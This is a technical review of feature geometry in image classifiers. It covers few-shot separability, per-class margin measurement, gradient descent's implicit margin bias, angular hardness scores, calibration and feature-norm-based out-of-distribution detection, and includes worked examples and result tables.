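Using a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues compared the predictions with measured errors for pairs of new object classes, with one, two or five examples per class, and found that they agreed well. The theory also matched data from the visual cortex of monkeys. But applying it requires estimating the means, variances and dimensions of the new classes, which takes many more examples than the few the method is meant to work with. The theory is therefore better for explaining why some pairs of classes are easier for a network to learn than for forecasting the error on an unlabelled class.

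High dimension is sometimes a disadvantage. Related work, which defines radius and dimension slightly differently, studies how many object classes a linear layer can separate under arbitrary two-way labels. The capacity per feature coordinate is about (1 + 1/R²)/D, where D is the dimension of a class and R is its radius relative to the distances between classes. More dimensions lower this capacity because the boundary must keep every point of every class on the correct side. Nearest-average classification uses only the class averages and needs most images, not all, to fall on the right side.

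Luthra and colleagues (2026) prove error bounds for few-shot classification whose leading term is the directional variance, with separate corrections for error in the estimated class centres. The bounds tracked the measured errors closely at realistic numbers of examples. They also show that if the directional variance is small for several independent ways of dividing the same data into equal halves, the directions that separate the halves must be nearly at right angles. One feature space can then serve several tasks with little interference. This would be impossible if the features collapsed completely onto one set of labels, because all images with the same label would then have identical features.

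### When a small spread helps

Much of the conflict disappears once new classes are distinguished from training classes. The few-shot argument requires the new classes to be tight relative to the distances between them, whereas Kornblith and colleagues measured the separation of the training classes. Training harder on the training classes can also shrink the new classes while reducing the distance between their means by a larger factor. If the scatter of two new classes falls to half but the distance between their means falls to a third, their normalised variance rises to (1/4)/(1/9) = 2.25 times its former value.

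In *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (NeurIPS 2025), Yoo, Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens in a simplified two-layer network that takes a single gradient step on a squared loss. The more a new class resembles the training data, the more tightly its features cluster. Greater similarity to the training classes also moves two new classes further apart if they fall on different sides of the training boundary, and closer together if they fall on the same side.

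Hui and colleagues deliberately put all four vehicles on the same side in their experiments, so training gave little pressure to keep their features apart. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so two new kinds of object will more often resemble different classes. The results on individual datasets suggest the same explanation. Switching from cross-entropy to the cosine loss lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points on cars, where the task is to distinguish many models that ImageNet groups into a few broad types. It lowered accuracy by only 1 point on pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds are ImageNet classes.

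Yoo and colleagues also tested their account on standard datasets, including photos of cars, birds, products and clothes. In most cases, new classes formed better clusters when the training classes came from the same domain. Adding related training classes improved the clusters, but adding unrelated ones did not. This qualifies the argument of Galanti and colleagues, which depends largely on the number of training classes. Additional classes help only if telling them apart requires distinctions that the new task also needs.

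Other few-shot experiments remain hard to reconcile. Kornblith and colleagues mention one group that improved few-shot accuracy by increasing class separation and another that did so by reducing it. Neither result is surprising if separation of the training classes is only a rough proxy. A better test would measure the directional variance of a sample of labelled images from the new task, and the distances between their means, across networks that differ only in how tightly they pack the training classes.

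## Measuring margins class by class

A class can be widely spread and still produce no errors, as long as few of its feature vectors come near the boundary with another class. Margins measure how near the vectors come to that boundary. Researchers use "margin" for at least three quantities, which can change independently.

### Three kinds of margin

- The *logit margin*, as before, is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring rival.
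- The *feature-space distance* is the shortest distance the feature vector would have to move for another class to draw level.
- The *input-space distance* is the length of the smallest change to the image itself that alters the label.

The difference between two logits changes fastest along the difference between the two class weights. The distance from a feature vector to the boundary between its correct class y and another class j is therefore

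(z_y − z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

In the three-class example, the feature vector with norm 4 at 0° has a logit margin of 6. The class weights are √3 ≈ 1.73 apart, so the feature-space distance is 6/√3 ≈ 3.46.

The nearest boundary does not always belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose one rival class has a logit 1.5 below the correct class's and a weight vector at distance 1 from the correct class's, while another has a logit 2 below and a weight vector at distance 4. The first boundary is 1.5 away and the second is only 0.5 away. Computing the distance for every rival and taking the smallest is therefore safer.

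The next table shows how rescaling affects the three quantities in the example. There are no biases, so none of these rescalings changes any image's predicted label.

| Change | Logit margin | Feature-space distance | Input-space distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3.46 | Unchanged |
| Features multiplied by 10 | 60 | 34.6 | Unchanged |
| Class weights multiplied by 10 | 60 | 3.46 | Unchanged |
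| Features multiplied by 10, class weights divided by 10 | 6 | 34.6 | Unchanged |

Comparing networks by feature-space distance therefore requires *normalisation*, which means dividing the distance by a quantity that grows with the features. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) divides by the square root of the layer's total variance, which is the root-mean-square distance of its vectors from their overall average. If all three classes in the example have shrunk to their means, this root is 4 and the normalised distance is 0.87. Multiplying the features by 10 leaves the normalised distance unchanged. For K balanced classes that have collapsed completely onto a simplex arrangement, the normalised distance is √(K/(2(K−1))), or 0.75 for ten classes and 0.71 for 1,000, which gives a reference value for real measurements.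 Stretching a single coordinate can still change the normalised distance.

The input-space distance has no such formula, because the boundary between two classes is curved in the space of images. Jiang and colleagues approximate it by dividing the logit difference by the length of its gradient with respect to the image. The approximation is accurate only if the logit difference is close to linear all the way to the boundary. The same method applies at any hidden layer, and it is exact for the feature vector because the logit difference is linear in the features, with gradient w_y − w_j.

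### A procedure for each class

1. For every training image, compute the logit margin and the feature-space distance, and record which class has the nearest boundary. Keep the misclassified images, whose values are negative.
2. Divide all distances by one number for the whole network. Dividing each class by its own scale would hide differences between classes.
3. For each class, report the 1st, 5th and 25th percentiles and the median, along with the share of values below zero, which is the class's error rate.
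4. For each class, report the most frequent rival and its share, first for all images and then for the lowest 5%.
5. Repeat the measurement on held-out images, using the same divisor.

The lower percentiles matter because an average can hide a group of failures. In this example, two classes each have 100 held-out images and the same mean logit margin. The last row assumes that only one wrong class has a non-negligible probability for each image, so the loss is log(1 + e^−m).

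| | Lorries | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margins | 50 images at 4, 50 at 6 | 90 images at 5.7, 10 at −1.3 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 5th percentile | 4.0 | −1.3 |
| Error rate | 0% | 10% |
| Average loss | 0.010 | 0.157 |

The dogs have the higher median margin but also all the errors, and their average loss is about 15 times as high. If the nearest rival is "cat" for all ten misclassified dogs, those ten photos are the ones to look at next. The problem may be harder to see on training images, because once the training error is zero, no margin is negative and only a low 1st or 5th percentile can still reveal it.

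In a simplex arrangement with tight clusters, all the rivals are almost equally near, and small deviations decide which one is nearest. With ten classes, the most frequent rival therefore means little if it accounts for little more than 11% of the images, but suggests a specific confusion if it accounts for 70%. It also helps to look at both classes in a pair, because a bias that favours cats moves the boundary towards the dogs, which shortens the dogs' distances and lengthens the cats' by the same amount. If two rare classes have merged, the distance formula divides zero by zero.

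Low percentiles are unreliable for small classes. If a class has 100 held-out images, 5 of them fall below the true 5th percentile on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The 25th percentile is safer for such classes, and averaging over several training runs also helps.

Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution of Classification Margins*, plotted margins by class for a small convolutional network over 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. With batch normalisation, the curve for label 9 (trucks in the dataset's usual numbering) rose and flattened more than that for label 3 (cats). This difference disappeared without batch normalisation. A gap between two classes' margins can therefore depend on how the network is trained as well as on the images.

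### Why gradient descent enlarges the smallest margin

Margins grow partly because the weights and features get longer and partly because their directions improve. To isolate the effect of direction in a linear model, we can divide the smallest margin in the training set by the length of all the weights taken together. This gives the *normalised margin*, which is largest for the max-margin classifier. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that gradient descent on separable classes turns the weights towards the max-margin direction.

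The argument has three steps:

1. On separable data, no finite weights minimise the loss, so the weights keep getting longer.
2. An example's pull on the weights falls roughly as e^−m, where m is its margin. Take two examples with margins of 1 and 2. The first pulls two to three times as hard as the second. When the weights are ten times as long, the margins are 10 and 20, and the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard.
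3. In the end, only the examples with the smallest margins, called *support vectors*, affect the direction of the weights. The weights become a combination of these examples, which is the condition that identifies the max-margin classifier.

The loss has no explicit margin term, and the starting point doesn't affect the final direction. If the layer has a bias, gradient descent treats it as one more weight, so the result differs slightly from a classifier that leaves the bias out of the weight vector's length. The theorem concerns the smallest margin in the whole training set, so it doesn't imply that every class's smallest margin, or the average margin, will rise.

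The normalised margin converges very slowly to its maximum. Each step raises the margin m by an amount proportional to e^−m, so after t steps the margin has grown only as log t, while the loss has fallen as 1/t. The gap between the normalised margin and its maximum shrinks as 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Halving it again takes a trillion steps.

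Increasing the step size to compensate for the fading gradient can speed this up. For linear models with an exponential loss, Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that doing so improves the rate to log(t)/√t, so halving the gap takes only a little more than four times as many steps. With a large constant step size, the direction still converges at the rate 1/log t, even when the steps are larger than classical theory considers stable, according to *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023). Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, add that large steps can leave, and sometimes amplify, components at right angles to the max-margin direction. The direction is still correct in the limit, but these components affect the weights at any finite time.

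The optimiser also affects the direction of the weights. In a small two-dimensional example, Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million passes through the data, and the weights still did not point in the max-margin direction, unlike those from gradient descent.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because the growing weights made the negative margins of misclassified images more negative. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using the validation error to decide when to stop training. These results are weaker evidence that margins keep improving accuracy after the network has fitted its training set. By pass 400, the training error was 0.07% and the validation error was already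 9.1%, so the next 3,600 passes lowered the validation error by only 0.2 percentage points.

### From linear models to deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend part of this theory to networks in which multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies every logit by c^L. A ReLU network with L layers and no biases has this property. The normalised margin is then the smallest training margin divided by the L-th power of the Euclidean norm of the full parameter vector.

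Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the classifier labels every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases. The smoothed version replaces the smallest margin with a smoothed minimum, and the difference between the two versions shrinks to zero. For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Lyu and Li prove less about where training ends, only that in the limit the parameters satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest normalised margin. These conditions guarantee the maximum in a linear model but not in a deep network, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct examples where gradient descent ends with a margin below the maximum.

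Their experiments show how much margins can grow without improving accuracy. They trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, increasing the learning rate as the loss fell. Between passes 38 and 10,000, the normalised margin grew about 21-fold, but test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%. The final training loss was about 10^−882, so small that they had to rewrite the loss computation. A milder form of this problem occurs in ordinary training, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + e^−m to 1 when the margin m exceeds about 17. The recorded loss can then be exactly zero for images with very different margins, which is another reason to compute margins from the logits.

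If each class collapses to a point and the points form a simplex, all training margins become equal. Banburski and colleagues tested how close networks come to this. The margins became more even over time with both batch normalisation and weight decay, but did not visibly even out without either of them. After 200 passes, the network trained on correct labels still had a few images with very small margins and a similar number with very large ones.

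### Do larger margins predict better generalisation?

A theoretical reason to expect this is that standard bounds on the error on new data are tighter for linear classifiers with a larger margin, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains. These bounds don't settle whether measured margins predict the performance of deep networks.

Jiang and colleagues trained 756 networks, varying settings such as width, normalisation, weight decay and data augmentation. They tried to predict each network's *generalisation gap*, its training accuracy minus its test accuracy. For each correctly classified training image, they computed the approximate distance to the boundary between its class and the highest-scoring other class, at four layers (the input and three hidden layers). They summarised each layer's distances with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles,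 and an upper and a lower limit that exclude outliers. They then predicted the gap with a linear regression on the logarithms of these 20 numbers. The table gives the adjusted R², the share of the variation in the gap that the regression accounts for, corrected for the number of predictors.

| Predictors | 216 nine-layer networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 324 ResNets, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
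| Four layers, normalised | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Logit margins divided by a measure of weight size | 0.73 | Not tested | Not tested |

These strong correlations held up on networks left out of the fit, where R² was 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96. Those values may be somewhat inflated, because Jiang and colleagues trained every configuration two or three times. Unless they kept the copies together, a network left out of the fit often had a near-copy in it. The lower values for the ResNets on CIFAR-10 partly reflect a narrow range of gaps, from 6 to 13.5 percentage points, compared with 1 to 75 on CIFAR-100.

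The results also show the limits of using last-layer margins alone. Margins from one layer were nearly enough to predict the gap on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 the best single layer explained less than half of the variation in the gap among ResNets. A small gap also does not imply high accuracy. Some networks had a small gap because strong weight decay had lowered their training accuracy.

Banburski and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish cars from birds, varying only the scale of the initial weights. They sorted each network's training margins, normalised them by the size of the weights, and computed the area under the resulting curve. When they divided the networks into groups of ten, a larger area went with a lower test error. Without a cutoff, this area is the average margin times the number of images. The average margin can therefore rank similar networks whose whole margin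 distributions shift together, although it can hide a weak class within a network. Since the scale of the initial weights drove all the differences between the networks, it might also have affected the test error in some way other than through the margins.

They also tested how much the images with small margins matter. After a network had fitted all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, they removed all but the 200 with the smallest margins and continued training. Test accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points in the best settings, by 2.9 in another, and by more than 20 in some others. This fits the theory that such images dominate late training. It doesn't show that 200 images are enough to train a classifier, because the network had already learned from all 50,000.

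The images with the smallest margins vary between runs. Two networks with initial weights drawn from the same distribution shared only about 60% of their 200 smallest-margin images. A list of difficult images from one run is therefore unreliable unless it recurs in other runs.

### Changing the margin directly

A correlation between margins and generalisation could arise because some training choices improve both. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* by controlling the margins directly. They scaled every image vector to the same length, used a squared loss that pushed all margins towards a chosen target, and rescaled each layer's weights to a fixed size after every step.

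The margin did matter in a standard setting, where the test accuracy of two-layer networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits rose with the target margin. Varying the scale of the initial weights, or varying the target margin without fixing the weights, gave nearly the same accuracy curve once the margin was divided by the size of the weights.

Two other experiments separated margins from generalisation:

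- *Random labels.* With ordinary training, a network that had learned correct labels had larger normalised margins than one that had learned random labels. By setting a high target for the second network, Farhang and colleagues reversed the order. The network with the larger margins then had a test accuracy of 10%, which is chance level, compared with 81% for the other.
- *Twin networks.* Two networks learned the same 500 correctly labelled digits with similar normalised margins, but one also had to learn 1,000 randomly labelled digits. Test accuracy was 81% for the first and 35% for the second.

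The twins show that a network's margins on a set of training images don't determine how it behaves on other images. A class-wise table has the same weakness, since wrongly labelled images in one class can worsen predictions for new images without reducing the margins of correctly labelled ones.

Farhang and colleagues explain the positive result with a model of very wide networks with random weights, in which a network's output on a new image is a signal plus noise. The signal grows with the target margin and the noise grows with the size of the weights, so a larger normalised margin means more signal relative to noise. If the model is right, averaging the outputs of many small-margin networks should help as much as a larger margin, because averaging reduces the noise. Their experiments on odd and even digits confirmed this prediction.

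The evidence supports using normalised margins to compare networks that have the same architecture, similar training and equally reliable labels. Jiang, Banburski and Farhang and their colleagues all tested predictions about whole networks, so ranking the classes within a network by training margin needs its own test. One such test is to compute the rank correlation across classes between 5th-percentile training margin and held-out error, then check whether it recurs in networks trained from other random seeds.

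### Large margins and small changes to the image

*Adversarial inputs* are images with small changes, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. A large feature-space distance doesn't rule them out, because the earlier layers can turn a small change in the image into a large change in the feature vector. If these layers stretch changes by a factor of at most β, then

input-space distance ≥ feature-space distance / β

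Suppose one network has a feature-space distance of 3.46 and a β of 2. Changing its label takes an image change of at least 1.73. Another network has a feature-space distance of 34.6 but a β of 100, so a change of 0.35 could be enough. Multiplying a network's features by 10 doesn't change this bound, because it multiplies both the distance and β by 10. The bound can be too pessimistic, since the largest stretch may occur for other images or in directions that don't lead towards a boundary.

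Feature margins and input margins can move in opposite directions. Jiang and colleagues compared a network trained on partly wrong labels, which had 55% test accuracy, with one that reached 85%. The better network had larger normalised distances at the hidden layers but slightly smaller ones at the input.

Lyu and Li tested robustness at five points in their long training run on handwritten digits, using an attack that searches for the smallest image change that alters the predicted label. Longer training generally improved robustness, and the last network was clearly more robust than the first to the larger changes they tested. But between pass 935 and pass 10,000, the normalised margin grew 2.6-fold while robustness to some sizes of change improved little or not at all. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's sensitivity to its input may also have changed during training.

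Finding the vulnerable classes therefore requires measuring the input-space distance itself, for example by attacking held-out images from each class and reporting the lower percentiles of the sizes of the successful changes. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the distance, because a better attack might need a smaller change.

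## Reading the length and direction of a single feature vector

Margins collected by class show which classes a network confuses, but in use the network classifies one image at a time, usually without a correct label. The softmax probability is an incomplete summary of a single image because it combines the feature vector's length and direction into one number. In the three-class example, a strong response in an ambiguous direction, with a feature vector of norm 4 lying 50° from its class weight, gets a probability of 77%. A weak response in a clear direction, with a vector of norm 1.26 pointing exactly along its class weight, gets the same probability.

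### Scoring one input

1. Run the image through the network in evaluation mode and record the feature vector, the logits and the predicted class.
2. Compute the feature norm.
3. Centre the feature vector and the class weights, and compute the angle between the feature vector and the weight of the predicted class.
4. Compute the gap between the two highest logits, and the gap between the cosine to the predicted class's weight and the next-highest cosine.
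5. Convert each number to a percentile among held-out images with the same predicted class.

The last step is needed because typical norms and angles vary between networks and often between classes. The logit gap equals the logit margin when the prediction is right, but it is also positive when the prediction is wrong, so a large gap does not prove that the prediction is correct.

### Which images are hard?

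Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Angular Visual Hardness*, asked whether length or direction better reflects how hard an image is for people. Their score, AVH, divides the angle between the feature vector and the correct class's weight by the sum of the angles to all class weights:

AVH = θ_y / (θ_1 + … + θ_K)

A higher AVH means a harder image. The feature vector at 50° in the three-class example has angles of 50°, 70° and 170°, so its AVH is 50/290, or 0.17. At 70° from the correct weight, where the prediction is wrong, AVH is 0.24. The feature norm cancels out.

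AVH requires the correct label, so for unlabelled images Chen and colleagues subtract each class's angle from 180° and divide the result by the sum of these differences over all classes. This gives each class a score that can replace its softmax probability.

The measure of an image's difficulty for people is its human selection frequency, the share of annotators who picked it as an example of its labelled class. The table gives the strength of each quantity's rank correlation with this frequency for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet validation images. Confidence here means the softmax probability of the correct class.

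| Score | All 29,987 images | 837 images with frequency up to 0.2 | 8,811 images with frequency above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVH | 0.36 | 0.228 | 0.094 |
| Confidence | 0.325 | 0.192 | 0.056 |
| Feature norm, rescaled within each class | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |

AVH's lead over confidence is statistically significant but small. By squared correlation, AVH accounts for 13% of the variation in the human ranking and confidence for 11%. The lead is even smaller in two older networks, AlexNet (correlations of 0.339 against 0.325) and VGG-19 (0.349 against 0.335).

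The norm's correlation is practically zero, but it looks too small even for unrelated rankings. With 837 images, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.03, some twenty times the reported value. The values for the other groups are similarly small, so the calculation is worth rechecking.

The result for the norm also depends on the network. When Chen and colleagues sorted the images into five groups by human selection frequency, the average norms differed clearly between groups in AlexNet and VGG-19, but hardly at all in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They connect this to the shortcut connections in ResNet and DenseNet, which carry activations past some layers. But these two networks also use batch normalisation, which the original AlexNet and VGG lack, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

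AVH is also useful for choosing which unlabelled images to train on. In *self-training*, a network labels new images and then trains on the labels rated most reliable. Chen and colleagues used the label-free version of their score to adapt a network from synthetic pictures of 12 kinds of object to real photos. Average accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 76.4% for the same method with softmax probabilities. The images AVH selected at the start had slightly lower confidence and shorter feature vectors than those selected by softmax, but their labels were right about equally often (84.4% and 84.8%). Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 78.9% on buses but fell from 72.0% to 60.0% on trucks.

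### Norms keep growing while angles level off

Chen and colleagues also trained all four networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images), cutting the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs. After each epoch, they measured the average norm and average AVH on the validation images.

The norm grew slowly at first and then climbed steeply after the first cut in the learning rate. AVH dropped sharply in AlexNet and VGG-19, then rose a little and settled. In ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, it fell slightly and soon levelled off. In all four networks, AVH stopped improving while the norm and the accuracy were still rising.

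They suggest that training has two phases. Early on, lengthening the feature vectors lowers the loss only a little because many images are still on the wrong side of a boundary, so the angles improve first. Once most images are classified correctly, longer feature vectors lower the loss even if their directions stay the same.

Length alone rarely changes a label, but Chen and colleagues explain that accuracy can still rise after the average angle stops improving, because images close to a boundary need only a tiny change in angle. In the three-class example, moving a feature vector from 61° to 59° corrects the label but lowers its AVH by less than 0.01. An average over all images can also stay level because some angles improve while others worsen.

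Chen and colleagues measured angles between single validation images and class weights over 90 epochs, while Papyan and colleagues measured angles between the class means of training images over 300 or 350 epochs. These differences may explain why Chen and colleagues saw a plateau, while the networks of Papyan and colleagues kept moving towards equal angles long after the training error had reached practically zero.

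These two angles can behave differently even in the same network. Suppose a class mean has length 4 and lies exactly along its class weight, while the held-out images of that class scatter around the mean by about 3, at right angles to it. A typical image then lies about 37° from the class weight. Hui and colleagues found that scatter on held-out images stays well above scatter on training images. The class means can therefore keep converging while the average angle of validation images stays the same. Measuring both angles at the same checkpoints would test this explanation.

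### Comparing only the nearest rival

With many classes, the denominator of AVH is nearly constant, so AVH measures little more than the angle to the correct class weight. Most angles are near 90°, so for 1,000 classes their sum is about 90,000°. If the angle to the nearest incorrect class weight falls from 80° to 40°, the image becomes far more ambiguous, but the sum changes by only 0.04%.

Peng, Islam and Tu (2022), in *Angular Gap*, make this criticism and propose a score that uses only the nearest rival:

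Angular Gap = cos θ_y − the largest cosine among the other classes

A small gap indicates a difficult image, and a negative gap means that another class weight is closer in angle. At 50° in the example, the gap is 0.64 − 0.34 = 0.30. If all class weights have the same length and there are no biases, the Angular Gap is the logit margin divided by the product of the feature norm and the weight length.

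Peng and colleagues trained their networks with a cosine loss at a scale of 30, so their results may not carry over to ordinary cross-entropy. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each judged by about 51 people, the rank correlation with human selection frequency was 0.378 for the Angular Gap, 0.368 for AVH and 0.266 for the highest softmax probability. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of photos with the ImageNet classes, the Angular Gap reached 0.379 and AVH 0.377 after the same calibration.

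The Angular Gap's advantage over AVH is too small to matter much. One of the reported calibration methods multiplies all cosines by the same positive number, which cannot change how the Angular Gap ranks the images. The correlation still rose from 0.378 to 0.382, so differences of this size can come from something other than the score, such as variation between runs. The Angular Gap is easier to interpret than AVH, though, because its sign shows which class is nearer.

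Peng and colleagues also report that feature norms grew slowly during training, even though a cosine loss does not depend on length. This is probably because the loss only pushes the feature vector at right angles to itself, and a finite step in that direction makes the vector slightly longer. For example, a step of 0.5 takes a vector of length 4 to a length of about 4.03. Growing norms are therefore not always evidence that the loss rewards length.

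### Norm and calibration

A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The *expected calibration error* is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. In *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021) attribute much of the calibration error on noisy or blurred images to the feature norm.

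In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the feature vectors of clean test images and their noisy copies had almost the same average norm throughout training, while their average cosines drifted apart. The calibration error rose most during a period when norms grew quickly and cosines changed slowly. Across four ResNets and three kinds of corruption, the error was higher at points in training where the norm was larger. A causal link is plausible because longer feature vectors usually make wrong predictions more confident too, but the correlation alone doesn't establish one, since two unrelated quantities will also be correlated if both grow during training.

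The remedy splits the norm into a part C that is the same for all images and a part specific to each image:

‖h‖ = C + ‖Δh‖

If two images have norms of 10 and 11 and the shared part is 9, the image-specific parts are 1 and 2. A difference of 10% becomes a factor of two. Tian and colleagues split the angle in a similar way, into an image-specific angle Δθ minus a shared angle. Assuming that the angle to the correct class is small, the logit becomes approximately

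logit = ‖w‖ · ((‖Δh‖ + β)/α) · cos Δθ

Here β is the shared length and α is the cosine of the shared angle. The network now outputs Δh instead of h, and training adjusts α and β along with the other parameters. A penalty keeps α close to 1. Training with the extra parameters creates the split. C cannot be read off an existing network, because the equation for the norm has many solutions.

After training, the method retunes β on held-out familiar images and multiplies the shared part by 1 − exp(−c‖Δh‖), so that an image with a short specific part also loses most of the shared length. Anyone reusing the method should check c, because the paper's text describes a 10% reduction for a norm one standard deviation below average, but the printed formula gives 90%.

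On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the calibration error of a ResNet50 fell from 0.170 to 0.057, while accuracy stayed at about 76%. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the error fell from 0.213 to 0.080. The ordinary networks in this comparison apparently had no tuning after training, so part of the improvement may come from the tuning rather than the split.

When Tian and colleagues divided each feature vector of a trained ResNet18 by its norm, accuracy stayed at 95.4% but the calibration error rose from 0.025 to 0.893. They conclude that the norm is important for calibration. However, dividing by the norm also shrinks all the logits and makes the probabilities nearly uniform, so the experiment does not show how much the differences in norm between images contribute. Replacing every norm with the average norm would test this, because it would keep the overall scale.

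### Why unfamiliar images often have short feature vectors

An *out-of-distribution input* is of a kind absent from the training data, such as a house number shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. The norm can help detect such inputs even if it doesn't show which familiar images are hard. Detection is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. For an ordinary ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, Tian and colleagues report 90.5% for the norm and 93.9% for the cosine. With their split, the norm reached 99.1%.

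Pearce and colleagues explain the small norms by comparing a network to a filter. Training tunes its units to patterns that distinguish the classes, and a unit responds most strongly when the image contains its pattern. Unfamiliar images contain fewer of these patterns, so the activations tend to be weaker. The patterns also rarely appear in their usual combinations, which lowers the feature vector's cosine with every class weight.

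To test the idea, they trained a network on handwritten digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, then fed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each digit contained noisy but recognisable features of that digit.

The arrangement of the class weights also affects how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs. In another experiment, Pearce and colleagues froze the weights for three digit classes in different positions and trained the rest of the network. Every arrangement gave an accuracy of about 99.5%, but only a simplex arrangement and freely trained weights gave a high AUROC on pictures of clothing. Widely separated class weights leave more room between the classes, where unfamiliar inputs can get low confidence.

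Liu and Qin (2023) propose another explanation, based on neural collapse, in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*. Training pushes the class means outwards into a simplex arrangement, so familiar images end up far from the origin. Unfamiliar images took no part in training, so nothing pushes their feature vectors outwards. Liu and Qin present this as an alternative to the interpretation of Park and colleagues (2023), who read the norm as the confidence of a classifier hidden in the network.

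The neural collapse explanation is incomplete. A simplex arrangement can be any size, so the pressure towards long feature vectors must come from the loss. The arrangement also describes centred class means, whereas Liu and Qin measure the norm of uncentred feature vectors. For example, the class means (9, 5, 5), (5, 9, 5) and (5, 5, 9) each have length 11.4, and their average has length 11.0. A feature vector at that average would belong to no class but would be only 4% shorter than the class means.

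The choice of norm points towards the filter explanation. Liu and Qin got their best results with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. ReLU features have no negative entries, so their L1 norm is the sum of the entries, and the midpoint in the example has the same L1 norm as the class means, 19. In a ReLU network, a small L1 norm therefore indicates weak activation overall rather than a position between the classes.

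### Combining direction and length

The detector that Liu and Qin built, called NCI, adds a term for direction to a term for length:

score = ‖w_c‖ · cos(w_c, h − h_G) + a · ‖h‖₁

Here c is the predicted class, h_G is the average training feature vector, ‖h‖₁ is the L1 norm, and a is a small positive number. A low score suggests an unfamiliar input. The first term depends on the angle between the centred feature vector and the class weight, and it allows larger angles for classes with longer weights. Liu and Qin chose the value of a using images of random noise, so the method needs no real examples of unfamiliar inputs.

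The table gives the average AUROC of several scores for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on six sets of unfamiliar images, and for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on five. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to stored training features. Scale rescales the activations, then uses the log-sum-exp of the logits. The ImageNet averages are calculated from the paper's values for the five sets, and the NCI average is 0.2 points higher than the one printed in the paper.

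| Score | CIFAR-10 network | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 89.8% | 81.6% |
| L1 norm alone | Not reported | 78.9% |
| NCI, direction only | 90.5% | 84.4% |
| NCI, direction and length | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2% | 82.6% |
| Scale | 86.0% | 90.3% |

On ImageNet, direction and norm each did worse alone than together. Adding the norm also raised the nearest-neighbour method's average there to about 85%. On CIFAR-10, the norm added nothing to NCI. Liu and Qin attribute the difference to the CIFAR-10 network's tighter clusters, which make direction informative enough by itself.

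NCI's main advantage is consistency. It has the highest average over the two networks, by a little over one percentage point, although it is not the best method for either. It takes about as long to run as computing the highest softmax probability. On two networks with a different architecture, the transformer, the norm raised the average from 93.3% to 93.6% on one and from 78.9% to 81.0% on the other.

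NCI's performance varies widely between kinds of unfamiliar image, which the averages don't show. For the ImageNet network, its AUROC was 97.0% on photos of plants and animals from iNaturalist, but only 73.9% on SSB-hard, a benchmark of unseen classes similar to familiar ones. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, NCI accepted 14% of the iNaturalist photos and 73% of the SSB-hard images.

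Even a good detector gives many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar. At the same threshold, NCI accepts an average of 39% of unfamiliar images, so it would flag about 61 of these 100, along with 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only about 11% of the flagged inputs would be unfamiliar.

### Tighter clusters can make detection worse

Ray (2026) reports in *Don't Collapse Your Features* that tightening the class clusters made unfamiliar inputs slightly harder to detect. Adding center loss, which penalises the distance between feature vectors and their class centre, raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but lowered its average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 94.8% to 93.7%. These inputs were house numbers, objects from 50 CIFAR-100 classes and random noise. The result is unexpected if unfamiliar images lie outside the clusters,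 because tighter clusters should leave more empty space around them.

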